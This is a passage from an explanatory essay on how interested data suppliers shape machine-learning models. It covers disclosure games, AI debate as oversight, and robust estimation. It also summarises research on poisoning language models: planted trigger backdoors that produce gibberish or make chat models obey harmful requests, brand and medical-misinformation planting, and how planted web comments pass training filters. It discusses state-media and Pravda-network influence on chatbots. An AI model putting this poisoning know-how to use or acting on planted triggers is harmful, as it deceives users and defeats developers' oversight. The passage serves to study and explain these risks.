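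The result reverses if each company can also publish results about the other's drug. Each then wants to expose its competitor, and consumers can learn everything. More generally, Gentzkow and Kamenica show that competition can leave people less informed than collusion would, depending on what the suppliers want, unless each supplier can by itself produce any more informative outcome that the suppliers could produce together. This condition fails when a collector buys data from several firms that each hold only their own records, however strongly the firms compete.

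Their result also assumes that information is free and that suppliers all act at once. When they take turns, everyone may stay quiet, because each fears that speaking would provoke the others into revealing something worse. *Efficient Communication in Organizations* (2022), by contrast, finds that consulting opposed parties in public, one after another, is efficient and robust to collusion when suppliers can misreport at a cost that depends on the size of the lie.

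Kartik, Lee and Suen (2019), in *A Theorem on Bayesian Updating and Applications to Communication Games*, found that when verifiable information is costly to disclose, each supplier may disclose less if it expects more from the others, and adding suppliers can even leave the recipient worse off. Gentzkow and Kamenica cite work by Bhattacharya and Mukherjee showing that when suppliers may or may not have information, a recipient can do best with suppliers who share the same extreme preference, rather than opposed ones. This is presumably because silence from two such suppliers is harder to attribute to a lack of information than silence from one.

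### A learner that distrusts gaps

An ordinary learner doesn't account for why a record is missing. To make predictions about a silent supplier, it relies on data from the suppliers that did report. This can reverse unravelling, so that more and more suppliers stay silent instead of disclosing.

Suppose a model predicts each implant maker's failure rate, using the maker's published rate if there is one and the average of all published rates if there isn't. The collector retrains it whenever the data changes. If all ten makers publish at first, the average is 5.5%, so makers 6 to 10 gain by withdrawing their figures. The average drops to 3%, and makers 4 and 5 withdraw. It then drops to 2%, and maker 3 withdraws. At 1.5%, maker 2 withdraws too. Only the best maker's figure is left, so the model predicts a 1% failure rate for the other nine makers, whose real average is 6%.

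To prevent this, the collector can build scepticism into the training data. Suppose a hospital group knows from its own purchases that it has fitted 1,000 of one maker's implants. It can count every missing record as a failure:

scored failure rate = (reported failures + missing records) / implants fitted.

If withheld results count as failures, a maker that has 100 failures and withholds 91 of them is scored at (9 + 91) / 1,000, which is still 10%. It gains nothing by hiding a failure and worsens its score by hiding a success. The classifiers that Krishnaswamy and colleagues designed for applicants who hide test scores have the same property.

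Counting missing patients as failures penalizes honest suppliers with gaps in their records. If the true failure rate is p and a share m of patients drops out of contact for reasons unrelated to the implant, the scored rate is p + m(1 − p). A device that fails 10% of the time scores 14.5% if its maker loses track of one patient in twenty. The rule can also misrank devices. An implant with a 1% failure rate and a tenth of its patients missing scores 10.9%, worse than a device with a 10% failure rate and complete records.

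A hospital group could accept that 5% of patients ordinarily go missing and assume that they fared like the rest. But the maker with 100 failures could then hide 50 of them and appear to have a failure rate of 50/950, or about 5.3%. This is Dye's problem again, because a supplier can pass off results it hid as data that went missing innocently. The more patients honest suppliers normally lose track of, the more the collector must either punish them or let dishonest suppliers hide failures. The strict rule at least gives every maker a reason to keep better track of its patients.

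To apply any such rule, a learner needs to know how many records should exist. Registers of implants or clinical trials can sometimes provide that number. But nobody has a list of the articles a company decided not to write, so a learner trained on web text can't count them against the company.

### AI debate

When there are no opposed suppliers, a designer can try to create them. In AI debate, two AI systems argue for opposing positions and a human judge decides who wins. Debate is part of research on scalable oversight, which looks for ways to supervise AI systems more capable than their supervisors. *Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models* (2026) traces debate to a 2018 paper by Geoffrey Irving, Paul Christiano and Dario Amodei. The judge's verdicts can also serve as training data, from which a model can learn which of its answers to repeat.

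If one of the two positions is correct, debate meets the condition that somebody always wants the truth known. But Milgrom and Roberts assumed that information can be verified, and a debater can make things up. The judge then needs the other debater to expose the falsehood, and must recognise which of them is right. Debaters built from the same model may also share a mistaken belief, and then neither will challenge it.

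Results from the newest experiments differ on who benefits from debate. *AI Debate Aids Assessment of Controversial Claims* (2025) compared debate with "consultancy", in which a single AI advises the judge, on factual claims about COVID-19. With debate, human judges were right 70.1% of the time. Language models that imitated people with particular backgrounds and beliefs about COVID-19 were right 78.5% of the time. This suggests that AI judges can be better than people at this task, but not how much of the difference comes from debate, because a language model may have seen the right answers in its training data.

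*Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not* (2026) addresses that problem by recording what judges believed before the debate. Human judges went from 41.3% correct to 57.61%, a statistically significant gain (p = 0.028), while weaker AI judges, according to the title, did not correct themselves. The human result is encouraging but modest, since judges were still wrong more than two times in five. The percentages would fit a sample of only 92 judgments, with 38 correct before and 53 after. The paper also claims that the benefit carries over to related subtopics, where accuracy rose from 50.56% to 58.43%, but with a p-value of 1.0 this rise is no evidence of a real effect.

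*Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models* is more optimistic about AI judges, but it uses them differently. The judge sees a problem, a proposed answer and a critic's stance or argument, and its verdict becomes a training reward. These verdicts might be useful even if debate rarely changes a judge's existing view. The two findings may therefore be compatible, but anyone who wants to train on debate verdicts should check that debate improves the judge's accuracy on the questions at hand.

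The gap in ability between judge and debaters also matters. The same paper reports work by Engels and colleagues (2025), who studied weaker AI systems overseeing stronger ones in four games: debate, the party game mafia, a search for hidden flaws in code, and war games. They measured ability with Elo ratings, which are used to rank chess players. For a given gap in ratings, debate had the highest success rate, but in every game oversight succeeded less often as the overseen system became stronger. We would expect this from Milgrom and Roberts's assumption, since a judge who falls further behind the debaters can verify less of what they say.

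## How much fabricated or coordinated data does it take to move a model?

A supplier that invents records can push a model further than a supplier that only withholds data, because it isn't limited to outcomes that occurred. How far it can push the model depends on how the learner combines the data it receives.

Suppose nine clinics report how long an implant lasts, and their answers are 10, 11, 12, 13, 14, 15, 16, 17 and 18 years. The mean and the median (the middle value) are both 14. The maker then sets up a sham tenth clinic, which reports 1,000 years. The mean rises to 112.6, but the median, now halfway between the two middle values, rises only to 14.5. If the sham clinic reported a million years instead, the mean would exceed 100,000 and the median would still be 14.5.

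More sham clinics can raise the median further, to 16 with four and to 18, the longest honest answer, with eight. With nine, half of all the reports are false, and the median is midway between 18 and whatever figure the maker invents, so the maker can raise it without limit.

The breakdown point of an estimate is the smallest share of the data that someone must fabricate to push the estimate as far as they like. It is one half for the median and practically zero for the mean of a large data set, because a single fabricated record is enough to move the mean any distance.

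Below its breakdown point, the median can still be wrong. If a share e of the data is false and all of it is extreme in the same direction, the median moves to the value that exceeds a share 0.5/(1 − e) of the honest data. That is the 56th percentile if 10% of the data is false, and the 83rd if 40% is. As with withheld records, more data doesn't help if the share stays the same. (The median does give some suppliers less reason to exaggerate, since a wild lie moves it no further than a mild one.)

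These results matter less when the outcome is yes or no, because no single record can have an extreme value. If the true failure rate is 10% and a tenth of the records are invented, the measured rate can be anywhere from 9% to 19%. The 9,000 invented successes that would bring the maker's rate down to 1% would be 90% of its records.

A model usually makes a separate prediction for each kind of case, and a small share of the whole data set can be a large share of the records for one kind. Suppose only 20 of 1,000 real patient records are for people over 90. Twenty invented records for that age group would make up about 2% of the whole data set, but half of the model's data on that group.

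Adding accurate records can also move a model. Shao finds that no method of training linear classifiers, which separate two classes with a straight boundary, is robust in general to an attacker who adds only correctly labelled points. Robust methods do exist when a clear gap separates the classes.

### When most of the data is false

No method can have a breakdown point above one half without outside help. Suppose 100 clinics each send in a file of implant records, with a failure rate of about 1% in 60 of the files and about 10% in the other 40. Perhaps the true rate is 1% and a rival company invented the 40 files, or the true rate is 10% and the maker invented the 60. If the forgers are careful, the collector receives the same data in both cases. A training method that uses only this data must then return the same model in both cases, and the model will be wrong in at least one of them.

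A collector who knows that most clinics are honest can settle on 1%. Without that knowledge, a method can at best offer both rates as candidates. The collector then needs outside information to choose between them, such as a few records it has verified itself.

It also matters whether the collector counts records or independent sources. A supplier who can cheaply open accounts or register clinics can produce most of the records while being only one source.

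### A response to a rare trigger

Language models train on so much text that any one supplier provides only a tiny part. In earlier experiments, researchers assumed that an attacker controls a fixed percentage of the text, such as 0.1%, which would be an enormous amount for a large model. On that assumption, bigger models should be harder to poison.

Souly, Rando and colleagues (2025) tested this assumption in *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples*. The team came mainly from the UK AI Security Institute, Anthropic and the Alan Turing Institute. They trained 72 models from scratch, with between 600 million and 13 billion parameters (the adjustable numbers inside a model), and gave the larger ones proportionally more text. They scattered 100, 250 or 500 poisoned documents among the ordinary ones, meant to make the model produce gibberish whenever a certain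 phrase appeared in the prompt.

They measured the perplexity of the output with and without the phrase. Perplexity is low for predictable text and high for random text, and a rise of 50 meant the output was noticeably worse. With 250 documents, the rise exceeded 200 at every model size, while 100 documents didn't work. The 250 documents made up 0.0035% of the training text for the smallest model and 0.00016% for the largest, so the effect changed little even though the share fell more than twentyfold.

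Two smaller experiments gave similar results. In one, the team resumed training an existing model with 6.9 billion parameters and taught it to switch from English to German after a trigger. Success again depended mainly on how many poisoned examples the model had seen. In the other, they fine-tuned two chat models to obey harmful requests containing a trigger, and increasing the clean data from 1,000 to 100,000 examples made little difference.

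Souly and colleagues suggest that larger models learn from fewer examples, which offsets the dilution. Another probable reason is that the clean text never shows what should follow the trigger, so adding more of it doesn't contradict the poisoned documents. These results are weak evidence about a supplier such as the implant maker, which wants favourable answers to ordinary questions about hip implants. People asking those questions won't include a secret trigger phrase. Thirteen billion parameters is also small by commercial standards, so assuming the number stays constant for the largest models is an extrapolation.

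### Users who coordinate

A theory developed for a different purpose helps explain why rare triggers are so easy to plant. In *Algorithmic Collective Action in Machine Learning*, Hardt, Mazumdar and colleagues (2023) studied users of an online platform who agree to change their own data to steer its algorithm. They had in mind people such as freelancers, whose work depends on how a platform classifies them, and didn't regard the practice as an attack. These users have legitimate interests that differ from the firm's.

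A share α of the users form the collective. The platform then trains on a mixture,

P = αP* + (1 − α)P₀,

where P₀ is the distribution of ordinary data and P* is the distribution of the members' altered data. Each member adds a signal to their input x, for example an unusual symbol in a résumé, which turns it into g(x). They also change the label to the one the collective wants, y*. Success, S(α), is the probability that the trained classifier gives the label y* to a randomly chosen person's input once somebody adds the signal to it.

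The bound on success has one more term, ξ, which is the probability that an ordinary input already looks like one with the signal. If the platform deploys the best possible classifier for the mixture, then, as the overview *Performative Prediction* (2023) states the result,

S(α) ≥ 1 − ((1 − α)/α) · ξ.

For each input, the best classifier picks the label that most often accompanies it in the training data. For an input x that carries the signal, the collective contributes αP*(x) of the label y*, and everyone else contributes at most (1 − α)P₀(x) of any other label. The collective can therefore lose only on inputs where P*(x) is at most ((1 − α)/α) · P₀(x). Summed over all inputs with the signal, its chance of losing is at most ((1 − α)/α) · ξ.

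If one ordinary record in 10,000 contains the signal, a collective of one user in 1,000 is guaranteed at least 90% success. If the signal is a feature that a tenth of all records share, the collective needs half of all users for the same guarantee. Fewer might be enough, since the formula gives only a lower bound, but the collective now has to outweigh everyone else's data on that feature.

A phrase that occurs nowhere else has a ξ of practically zero, so the bound guarantees success to a collective of any size. But the theorem assumes a classifier fitted to the exact mixture, while a real model needs enough examples of the signal to learn it. This may be why 250 documents worked and 100 didn't.

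The original paper includes another factor, which measures how strongly the ordinary data favours some other label over y*. A small collective can therefore have a real effect even on a common subject if the existing evidence is almost evenly balanced. This seems important for commercial suppliers, because it is presumably easier to make a model favour one of two similar cars than to make it rate a notoriously bad car as good.

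### From résumés to playlists

Hardt and colleagues tested their theory on nearly 30,000 freelancers' résumés. They trained a small language model more than 2,000 times to predict which of ten computing skills each person had. When the collective could change both the text and the labels, it needed less than 0.5% of the training data, or fewer than 125 résumés, to control the model's predictions.

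People can't always choose their own labels. When members could only change the text, and only on résumés that already had the target skill, they needed about 10% of the résumés with that skill, or 1% to 5% of the whole data set. Even then, the model reliably listed the skill but didn't reliably rank it first. The collective did better when the researchers replaced some of the other labels with random ones, as the theory predicts, because this weakened the competing evidence.

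More training passes over the data also helped the collective. The theory predicts this too, since its guarantee weakens as the classifier gets further from optimal. Hardt and colleagues corrected their treatment of imperfect classifiers in 2024. So a platform can't defend itself just by training more thoroughly.

A collective also has to persuade people to join. Suppose membership costs c, members get a benefit equal to the collective's success rate S(α), and outsiders get a fraction γ of that benefit. Joining is worthwhile only if S(α) is greater than c/(1 − γ). If c is 0.2 and γ is 0.5, nobody should join until the success rate passes 40%, so someone may have to subsidise the first members. A company that controls thousands of accounts doesn't have this problem, which gives it an advantage over thousands of real people with a shared grievance.

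Poor coordination can weaken a collective more than small size does. In *Sync or Sink* (2025), a collective of 0.25% of users with a noise level of 10% did better than one twice as large with a noise level of 40%. *Algorithmic Collective Action with Two Collectives* (2025) studies two rival groups that alter résumés at the same time, and *A Statistical Framework for Algorithmic Collective Action with Multiple Collectives* (2026) extends the bounds on success to several groups.

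The idea also works outside classification. *On the Societal Impact of Machine Learning* (2025) describes an experiment on a music recommender that uses a transformer, the same type of network as modern language models. Participants add one song to their playlists, and the trained system then recommends that song more often. None of these experiments used a chat model, and their thresholds may not carry over to one.

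### Subjects that other data covers

Experiments on what language models say about ordinary subjects are closer to what most suppliers with a stake in the output want to achieve. Graf, Hajishirzi and colleagues (2026), in *Pretraining Data Can Be Poisoned through Computational Propaganda*, trained models on web text that included a little material favouring one company over a competitor (Citroën over Renault, Boeing over Airbus, or Pfizer over Moderna). They then measured how often a model gave a higher probability to a statement favouring the promoted company than to the same statement with the names swapped. Models trained without the planted text did so 52% to 55% of the time.

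The table shows how many percentage points this figure rose when planted text made up 0.001% or 0.1% of the training text. Instruction tuning, the later stage that teaches a model to answer requests, used no planted text.

| Parameters | Before tuning, 0.001% | Before tuning, 0.1% | After tuning, 0.001% | After tuning, 0.1% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 65 million | +3.0 | +18.6 | +1.8 | +7.4 |
| 150 million | +4.7 | +20.1 | +3.1 | +5.6 |
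| 260 million | +6.5 | +19.6 | +4.2 | +4.9 |
| 709 million | +11.1 | +20.7 | +1.5 | +0.9 |
| 1.3 billion | +11.2 | +19.0 | +2.3 | +2.6 |

Before tuning, the number of planted tokens (words or pieces of words) again seems to matter more than their share. About 260,000 of them, or 0.01% of the text, moved the smallest model by 9.5 points, while about 284,000, or 0.001% of its text, moved a model eleven times as large by 11.1 points.

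The effect is much weaker than with a trigger, though. The 0.001% dose for the largest model is about 520,000 tokens, slightly more than the 420,000 in the 250 documents that made a 13-billion-parameter model produce gibberish in response to a trigger. This dose raised the promoted company's score by 11 points, and only about two of those remained after tuning. The clean models had almost no preference, so the experiment doesn't show how much text it would take to reverse an established one.

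Medical misinformation is a harder test, because a model's training data should already contain plenty of correct medical information. In a 2025 *Nature Medicine* study, Daniel Alber, Eric Oermann and colleagues planted AI-generated medical falsehoods in the Pile, a popular training data set. NYU Langone, Oermann's hospital, reports that corrupting as little as 0.001% of the data significantly increased the risk of medical harm, but doesn't say by how much. Clinicians judged how harmful the passages the models wrote were, without knowing which model had written each one.

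That percentage is a share of all the training data. The planted text could be a much larger share of the data on a narrow medical topic, as with the patients over 90. The study therefore doesn't show that a few falsehoods can outweigh a large and consistent medical literature.

Standard medical tests failed to detect the poisoned models. *Adversarial prompt and fine-tuning attacks threaten medical large language models* reports that GPT-4o fine-tuned on poisoned medical data also scored close to clean versions on such tests. A broad test contains few questions on the subject a supplier cares about, so a good overall score is weak evidence that nobody has tampered with the data.

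### Answers and decisions

Even a question on the right subject may not reveal the damage. In *Misinformation Without Triggers*, Tian and Rizoiu (2026) further trained eight existing models on false statements, such as that the capital of France is Berlin, with 1,000 statements for each country. For comparison, they gave other copies the same amount of training on true statements. When asked directly, the models trained on false statements preferred the false capital 95.8% to 100% of the time.

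Each model then played a game in which it answered seven yes-or-no questions, such as whether the capital of France was one of four named cities, and a fixed rule used the answers to pick one of eight cities. The rule picked the false capital only 1.7 to 14.4 percentage points more often than after training on true data. Total accuracy fell by up to 26.4 points, partly because a mixture of true and false answers often made the rule pick a city that was neither the true capital nor the false one.

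Some models also made the wrong decision despite giving the right answer. In one set of runs with half as many false statements, the smallest model switched from the true capital to the false one on 63 game boards. On 26 of those boards, it still preferred the true capital when asked directly.

A second experiment used real Facebook posts that falsely claimed police had arrested more than 180 people for arson over Australia's 2019–20 bushfires. Police had reported legal action against 183 people, 24 of whom faced charges for allegedly lighting fires on purpose. Tian and Rizoiu trained a model on 100 passages containing the false claim, which made up 1.76% of the text in that round of training. Most of the test prompts did not mention arson, but the model asserted arson arrests in 15 of 36 answers about the fires, compared with 3 of 36 after training on corrected posts and 1 of 36 after training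 on neutral text.

Only 7 of those 15 answers gave the number 183. To find out whether the number or the wording had taught the model the story, the researchers varied each separately. Passages that described 24 "arrests for arson" produced claims of arson arrests in 58.3% of answers, although 24 was correct. Passages that gave the number as 183 but described charges over deliberately lit fires produced none. A supplier could therefore spread a false story with accurate figures, and a collector who checks only the figures would miss it.

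Both experiments made the supplier's task easier than usual by concentrating the false text at the end of training. A company whose text is spread through the original training data would probably need far more of it to overturn a fact as well documented as the capital of France.

### What filtering and later training remove

Developers don't train on everything their crawlers collect. Graf and colleagues simulated comments on web pages and followed them through an open pipeline. Only 3.4% of the pages they sampled had comments. On those pages, 71.9% of the simulated comments survived conversion to plain text, and 5.5% of those passed the language and quality filters. Overall, the pipeline removed about 96% of the simulated comments on these pages.

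Overall, a planted comment on a randomly chosen page had a 0.13% chance of reaching the training data. At roughly this rate, the paper estimates that getting 250 documents through would take attempts on 100,000 to a million pages, which it describes as feasible for someone with automated tools. These figures apply to one pipeline, and commercial developers may filter more strictly.

The filters weren't screening for deception, however. They let through 7.2% of genuine comments, a rate only slightly higher than for the planted ones. The researchers also had the text rewritten by machine, as some developers do before training. This removed gibberish and repetitive instructions but preserved about two-thirds of the claims meant to change a model's beliefs. Rewriting is therefore less of an obstacle to a supplier who writes fluent, ordinary-looking praise for its product than to a saboteur.

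Later training also removes some effects better than others. Instruction tuning erased most of the brand preference in the larger models. Souly and colleagues found that more training on clean text slowly weakened the trigger that switched a model into German, but they didn't test the full tuning that commercial models go through. They cite earlier work in which triggers for gibberish survived such tuning in models with up to 7 billion parameters. Perhaps tuning changes how a model talks about common topics such as cars and vaccines but rarely affects how it responds to a trigger phrase that nobody normally uses.

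Developers can also screen what a model writes. The *Nature Medicine* team built a checker that compares medical statements with a database of known relationships, and it caught 91.9% of the harmful content from poisoned models. A checker's usefulness also depends on how often it flags correct advice and whether its database covers the subject.

Correcting a model with true statements may repair only part of the damage. Tian and Rizoiu first tried further training that left out the countries concerned, and in one study the false capitals rose from 121 to 146 of 165 answers. Training on the true capitals worked much better by the usual test, with models again preferring the right city in at least 96.4% of direct comparisons. But in the guessing game the corrected models were right only 10.8% of the time, slightly worse than chance, while models that had never learned the falsehoods scored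 88.4% after the same extra training.

That failure occurred when false statements had replaced the true ones. When both were present, as they usually would be on the web, the corrected models still got 82.7% of the games right. The failure comes from three runs of a small model, so it may not hold for larger ones.

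## Are interested parties already shaping what language models learn?

Governments and companies publish huge amounts of text that serves their interests, much of it on the open web, where developers collect training data. To show that one of them has shaped a model, a researcher has to establish that it produced the text, that the text entered the training data, and that the text changed the model's answers. It is usually easy to document who produced the text, but much harder to prove that it entered the training data, because most developers keep that data private. A change in the model's answers can also have many other causes.

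Text can also affect a chatbot's answers without being used in training. Many chatbots search the web when someone asks a question and write an answer from the pages they find, which engineers call retrieval. A planted page can affect these answers soon after it appears, but only while the search still finds it. Training changes the model itself, so a page used in training can affect answers even after it is taken down.

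### Chinese state media

The evidence is most complete for the Chinese government. In *State media control influences large language models*, Waight, Yang and colleagues (2026) followed the government's text through all three steps.

They began with two collections of articles that the state had written or selected. One held 530,694 articles from party and commercial newspapers, based on scripts from the central government. The other held 198,872 articles from Xuexi Qiangguo, an app that teaches Xi Jinping's political thought and carries approved content.

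They then searched for this wording in the Chinese part of CulturaX, an open training set derived from Common Crawl, a public archive of web pages. They scored each pair of documents by comparing their five-word sequences, from 0 if the documents share none to 1 if they contain the same sequences in the same proportions. They counted scores as low as 0.2 as matches because a web page also contains adverts and other text around the article. At that level, people who read the pairs generally suspected that one document had copied from the other, or that both had copied from a common source.

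About 3.1 million documents matched, or 1.64% of the total. That is 41 times the number from Chinese-language Wikipedia, partly because Wikipedia makes up only 0.04% of the collection. The share ranged from 3% to 24% among documents that mentioned political leaders or institutions, but was close to the average for soccer and the weather. Only 12% of the matching documents came from a known government or news site, so a developer who blocked all those sites would still collect most of the state's wording from other sites.

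Commercial developers might not use CulturaX, so the team also looked for traces of state text in those developers' models. They took 1,000 twenty-word phrases typical of the state articles, gave each model the first ten words of each phrase and checked whether it produced the rest. Models from OpenAI and Anthropic completed 3% to almost 10% of the phrases, at least as high a rate as for phrases typical of the Chinese web in general. The team estimated that the state phrases were harder to guess than the general ones, so they were probably in the models' training data. The test can't show how often they appeared there or which sites they came from.

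To test whether such text changes a model's answers, the team further trained copies of Llama 2, an open model from Meta with 13 billion parameters. They trained separate copies on scripted news, on other state-controlled news about the same topics from the same dates, and on random Chinese web pages. They then asked each copy 144 questions in Chinese about China. After training on only 6,400 scripted articles, the model gave answers more favourable to the government than the original model's almost 80% of the time.

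All three kinds of text shifted the answers in that direction, so part of the effect came from training on Chinese text of any sort, but the scripted news had the largest effect. When the team asked whether China is an autocracy, the original model and the copy trained on 64,000 random pages both answered that it is, while the copy trained on 64,000 scripted articles answered that China is a democratic country.

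This experiment probably exaggerates what happens in ordinary training. In the Good Authority article *State media control impacts the output of U.S.-based LLMs*, the team advises caution because recently added documents have more influence on a model. Llama 2 had also previously been trained on relatively little Chinese text, so there was less to offset the effect of the scripted articles.

The extra training affected answers in Chinese more than answers in most other languages. So if commercial models have learned from Chinese state media, their answers should be more favourable to China's government in Chinese than in English. The team put the same questions to GPT-3.5 in both languages, translated the answers into one language and showed the unlabelled pairs to nine research assistants. For questions about China, the assistants judged the answer to the Chinese-language version more favourable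 75.3% of the time, compared with about half the time for questions about other subjects.

When a language model was the judge, the gap between languages was wider for bigger models. The judge preferred the Chinese version 72.6% of the time for GPT-3.5 and 84.0% for GPT-4o. For Claude, the rate was 68.8% for Sonnet and 88.2% for the larger Opus. The pattern also held for questions that real people had typed into ChatGPT or posted on Chinese question-and-answer sites.

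This gap could have other causes. People who write in Chinese may on average think better of China's government than people who write in English, and a model would pick up that difference even without scripted text. Censorship also removes critical text, so the Chinese web is filtered evidence on a national scale. A comparison between languages measures the combined effect of these causes. Only the experiment with Llama 2 isolates the effect of scripted text, and it used a small model.

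### Other countries and newer models

Waight and colleagues then looked at 37 countries that are each home to at least 70% of the world's speakers of their language. For each country, they asked roughly 134 questions in both the local language and English. The less press freedom a country had, the more often the local-language answer was more favourable to those in power than the English one. The result held when they used Chinese or Spanish instead of English. Countries without a free press differ from others in many ways, so this correlation proves little by itself, but the Chinese findings would lead us to expect it.

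The same mechanism can also spread useful information. In a smaller study of vaccine schedules from more than 59 countries, the team found signs that public health institutions also influence models, and that this influence depends on whether a language is spoken mainly in one country.

The paper was in review for almost a year and a half, and most of the models it covers are now out of use, so the team repeated its main tests on current ones. Messing, a member of the team, reports a correlation of −0.89 between press freedom and pro-government answers across 38 countries. Every current model still gave more favourable answers about China's leaders and institutions in Chinese than in English. The current models also completed the state phrases far more often than the old ones did. But they completed ordinary Chinese phrases more often too, so they may just memorise more text in general.

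In the new results, DeepSeek V4 Pro, a Chinese model, was overwhelmingly favourable to China in both languages. Comparing the languages would understate any slant that had spread to English, because the method works only if the influence stays mostly in one language.

This influence doesn't have to be planned. According to Good Authority, the team has no evidence that governments were trying to influence language models in the past. China's officials may have been writing only for Chinese readers, but they are still an interested party. Now that the effect is public, other governments have a reason to seek it. *The World as Viewed by 136 Countries* (2026) presents an open collection of 118 million state media articles that should help researchers look for state text in training sets outside China.

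### The Pravda network

Some suppliers seem to publish mainly for machines. The Pravda network is a group of websites that repost pro-Russian material in dozens of languages. It published more than 3.6 million articles in 2024, according to figures from the American Sunlight Project, a US nonprofit, cited in Axios' *Russian disinformation floods AI chatbots, study finds* (2025). Hardly anyone seems to visit the sites. The Decoder reports that one had fewer than 1,000 visitors a day.

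The nonprofit found the sites so awkward for people to use that it suspected the intended audience was automated systems, and it named the tactic "LLM (large language model) grooming". The nonprofit inferred this motive, and its researchers wrote only of a "potential intent" to influence chatbots in the Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists article *Russian networks flood the Internet with propaganda, aiming to corrupt AI chatbots*.

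John Mark Dougan, an American propagandist in Moscow, made a more direct statement. *A Well-funded Moscow-based Global 'News' Network has Infected Western Artificial Intelligence Tools* (Sadeghi and Blachez, 2025) quotes him telling Russian officials that "we can actually change worldwide AI". But Dougan has a different network, of 167 websites, according to Business & Human Rights Resource Centre's *AI chatbots spread Russian propaganda*. His remark shows that somebody in Moscow had the idea of influencing AI, but not what the Pravda sites are for.

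The evidence that Pravda articles entered training data is much weaker than the evidence that Chinese state media did. Sadeghi and Blachez, who work for NewsGuard, a company that tracks misinformation, wrote that the Pravda network was infiltrating the "retrieved data" of chatbots. Meduza reported the same findings under the headline *Russian disinformation network flooded training data to manipulate Western AI chatbots* (2025). NewsGuard had tested chatbots' answers, and a false answer doesn't show whether the chatbot learned the claim in training or had just found it online.

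DFRLab's *Russia-linked Pravda network cited on Wikipedia, LLMs, and X* (2025) raises the concern that Pravda sites could affect models indirectly through links on Wikipedia, which developers commonly train on. However, a footnote link exposes a model to much less than the linked article would, unless an editor has also copied the article's claim into the Wikipedia text.

### Two audits, two answers

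NewsGuard tested ten leading chatbots on 15 false stories from the network. According to UNITED24 Media, it asked about each story in three ways: innocently, with a leading question, and as someone who wanted to spread the story would. The chatbots repeated the false story in 33.55% of the 450 answers, debunked it in 48.22% and gave no real response in 18.22%, and seven of the ten cited Pravda articles as sources, according to Gizmodo's *Russia is grooming global AI models to cite propaganda sources*.

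A few weeks later, another team, Alyukov, Makhortykh and colleagues (2025), reported a far lower figure in *LLMs grooming or data voids?*. They put 13 questions to ChatGPT, Copilot, Gemini and Grok, asking each question four times from Manchester and four times from Bern, for a total of 416 answers. Only 21 answers (5%) supported a false claim. Pravda sites were cited in 34 answers (8%), and only four of those used the citation to support a false claim.

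Wording is probably the main reason for the difference. One of NewsGuard's questions was "Why did Zelenskyy ban Truth Social?", according to Euromaidan Press' *Russian propaganda network Pravda tricks 33% of AI responses in 49 countries* (2025). Ukraine's president never banned Donald Trump's social network, which wasn't available in the country anyway. Alyukov and colleagues asked "Did Zelensky ban Truth Social?" and told the chatbot to answer yes or no, explain, and list its sources. Their yes-or-no question encourages the chatbot to check whether the ban happened, while NewsGuard's presupposes the ban and leaves only the reason for it to be explained.

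The choice of stories also affects the results. Ten of the 13 questions, including five from NewsGuard, covered obscure claims. The other three covered well-known claims that major news organisations had already debunked, and none of the 96 answers to those questions cited a Pravda site.

Alyukov and colleagues also object that NewsGuard counted answers as repeating falsehoods even when the chatbot flagged the claim as disinformation. In its earlier audit of Dougan's network, NewsGuard counted 181 of 570 answers as repeating falsehoods, but 29 of those carried a disclaimer. Excluding them would lower the rate from 31.75% to 26.7%. If the Pravda audit was similar, this way of counting explains only about five points of the nearly 29-point gap.

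The choice of chatbots may also matter. In the later audit, Copilot produced 28 of the 34 Pravda citations and cited the network in more than a quarter of its answers. Grok produced the other six, and ChatGPT and Gemini produced none. An average over four chatbots can change a lot if one is replaced. The date may matter too, because the later team ran its questions on 22 April 2025, almost seven weeks after NewsGuard published its audit. By then, news coverage of that audit had put debunkings of some of these stories on the web. Measuring how much each factor contributes would require putting both sets of questions to the same chatbots on the same day.

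### Subjects that nobody else covers

Alyukov and colleagues found little evidence for grooming and instead blame "data voids", subjects on which little reliable text exists. A chatbot that searches for an obscure claim may find only the sites that invented it. All 34 Pravda citations came in response to narrow questions about such claims. Gemini's answers also support this view. Gemini never cited a Pravda site but gave 14 of the 21 false answers, so most of the falsehoods had no visible connection to the network.

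The two explanations can both be true. A supplier needs the least text where there is a void, as with a rare trigger phrase. Alyukov and colleagues reply that the Pravda sites translate everything they can find, whether or not Western media cover it, which doesn't look like an effort to target voids. But a network that copies everything will fill some voids by chance. The dispute is therefore mostly about intent, and chatbots are vulnerable either way.

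More recent tests suggest that newer models still have this vulnerability. Global Disinformation Index's *Russia benefitting from Data Voids to influence LLMs* (2026) tested two models on subjects deliberately chosen because they had little or no mainstream coverage, gathering 128 answers from each model. Claude Sonnet 5 repeated contested or false claims from Kremlin-aligned sites in 70% of its answers, and Mistral Large did so in 71%. These rates don't measure how often this happens in ordinary use, and they include contested claims as well as false ones.

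The British think tank Demos got a result in between. It asked five models, in English, French and German, about 50 stories from the Foundation to Battle Injustice, an organisation founded by the mercenary leader Yevgeny Prigozhin and sanctioned by the EU and US. According to Lasi.lv's *Mākslīgā intelekta čatboti citē Kremļa propagandu*, a Latvian news report on the study, 16.6% of the answers repeated or supported the material in a way that could help it spread. Another 30.9% discussed the subject without mentioning that the information came from a sanctioned source, and 52% rejected the claims. OpenAI replied that its model in the study was no longer in use and had only been available to developers.

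Such rates are hard to turn into a number of people. American Sunlight Project's *How many LLM users are exposed to Russian propaganda?* estimates that chatbots in the EU give at least 500,000 "Russian-influenced" answers about Ukraine a month. It multiplies survey data on who uses chatbots for news by each country's population, then uses Google searches to estimate how often people ask about Ukraine. The figure is best read as a rough guess, because people may well ask chatbots different things than they ask Google, and an answer can be "influenced" without being false.

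All of these tests mainly provide evidence about retrieval. To isolate the effect of training, a researcher could switch off web search and ask a model about a detail that appears only on Pravda sites. If the model still produced the detail, it probably learned it in training.

### Companies that write for chatbots

For decades, companies have tried to get their pages to the top of search results. The equivalent for chatbots is generative engine optimisation, adapting a page so that AI systems use it as a source more often. According to Lasi.lv, the Demos researchers warned that states could use these methods too. One of them, Carl Miller, worried that the firms offering this service are rapidly developing skills that hostile actors could also use, though he stressed that he wasn't accusing the firms of fighting an information war for anybody.

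The research on data voids suggests how a company could shape a chatbot's answers while appearing honest. Suppose an implant maker finds that no independent source discusses how long its device lasts in runners under 50. It can publish a page on that question with its best results, all true. A chatbot that searches for an answer will then find only that page, written by the company with the most to gain. The maker can also test its work by asking the chatbot the question, editing the page and asking again.

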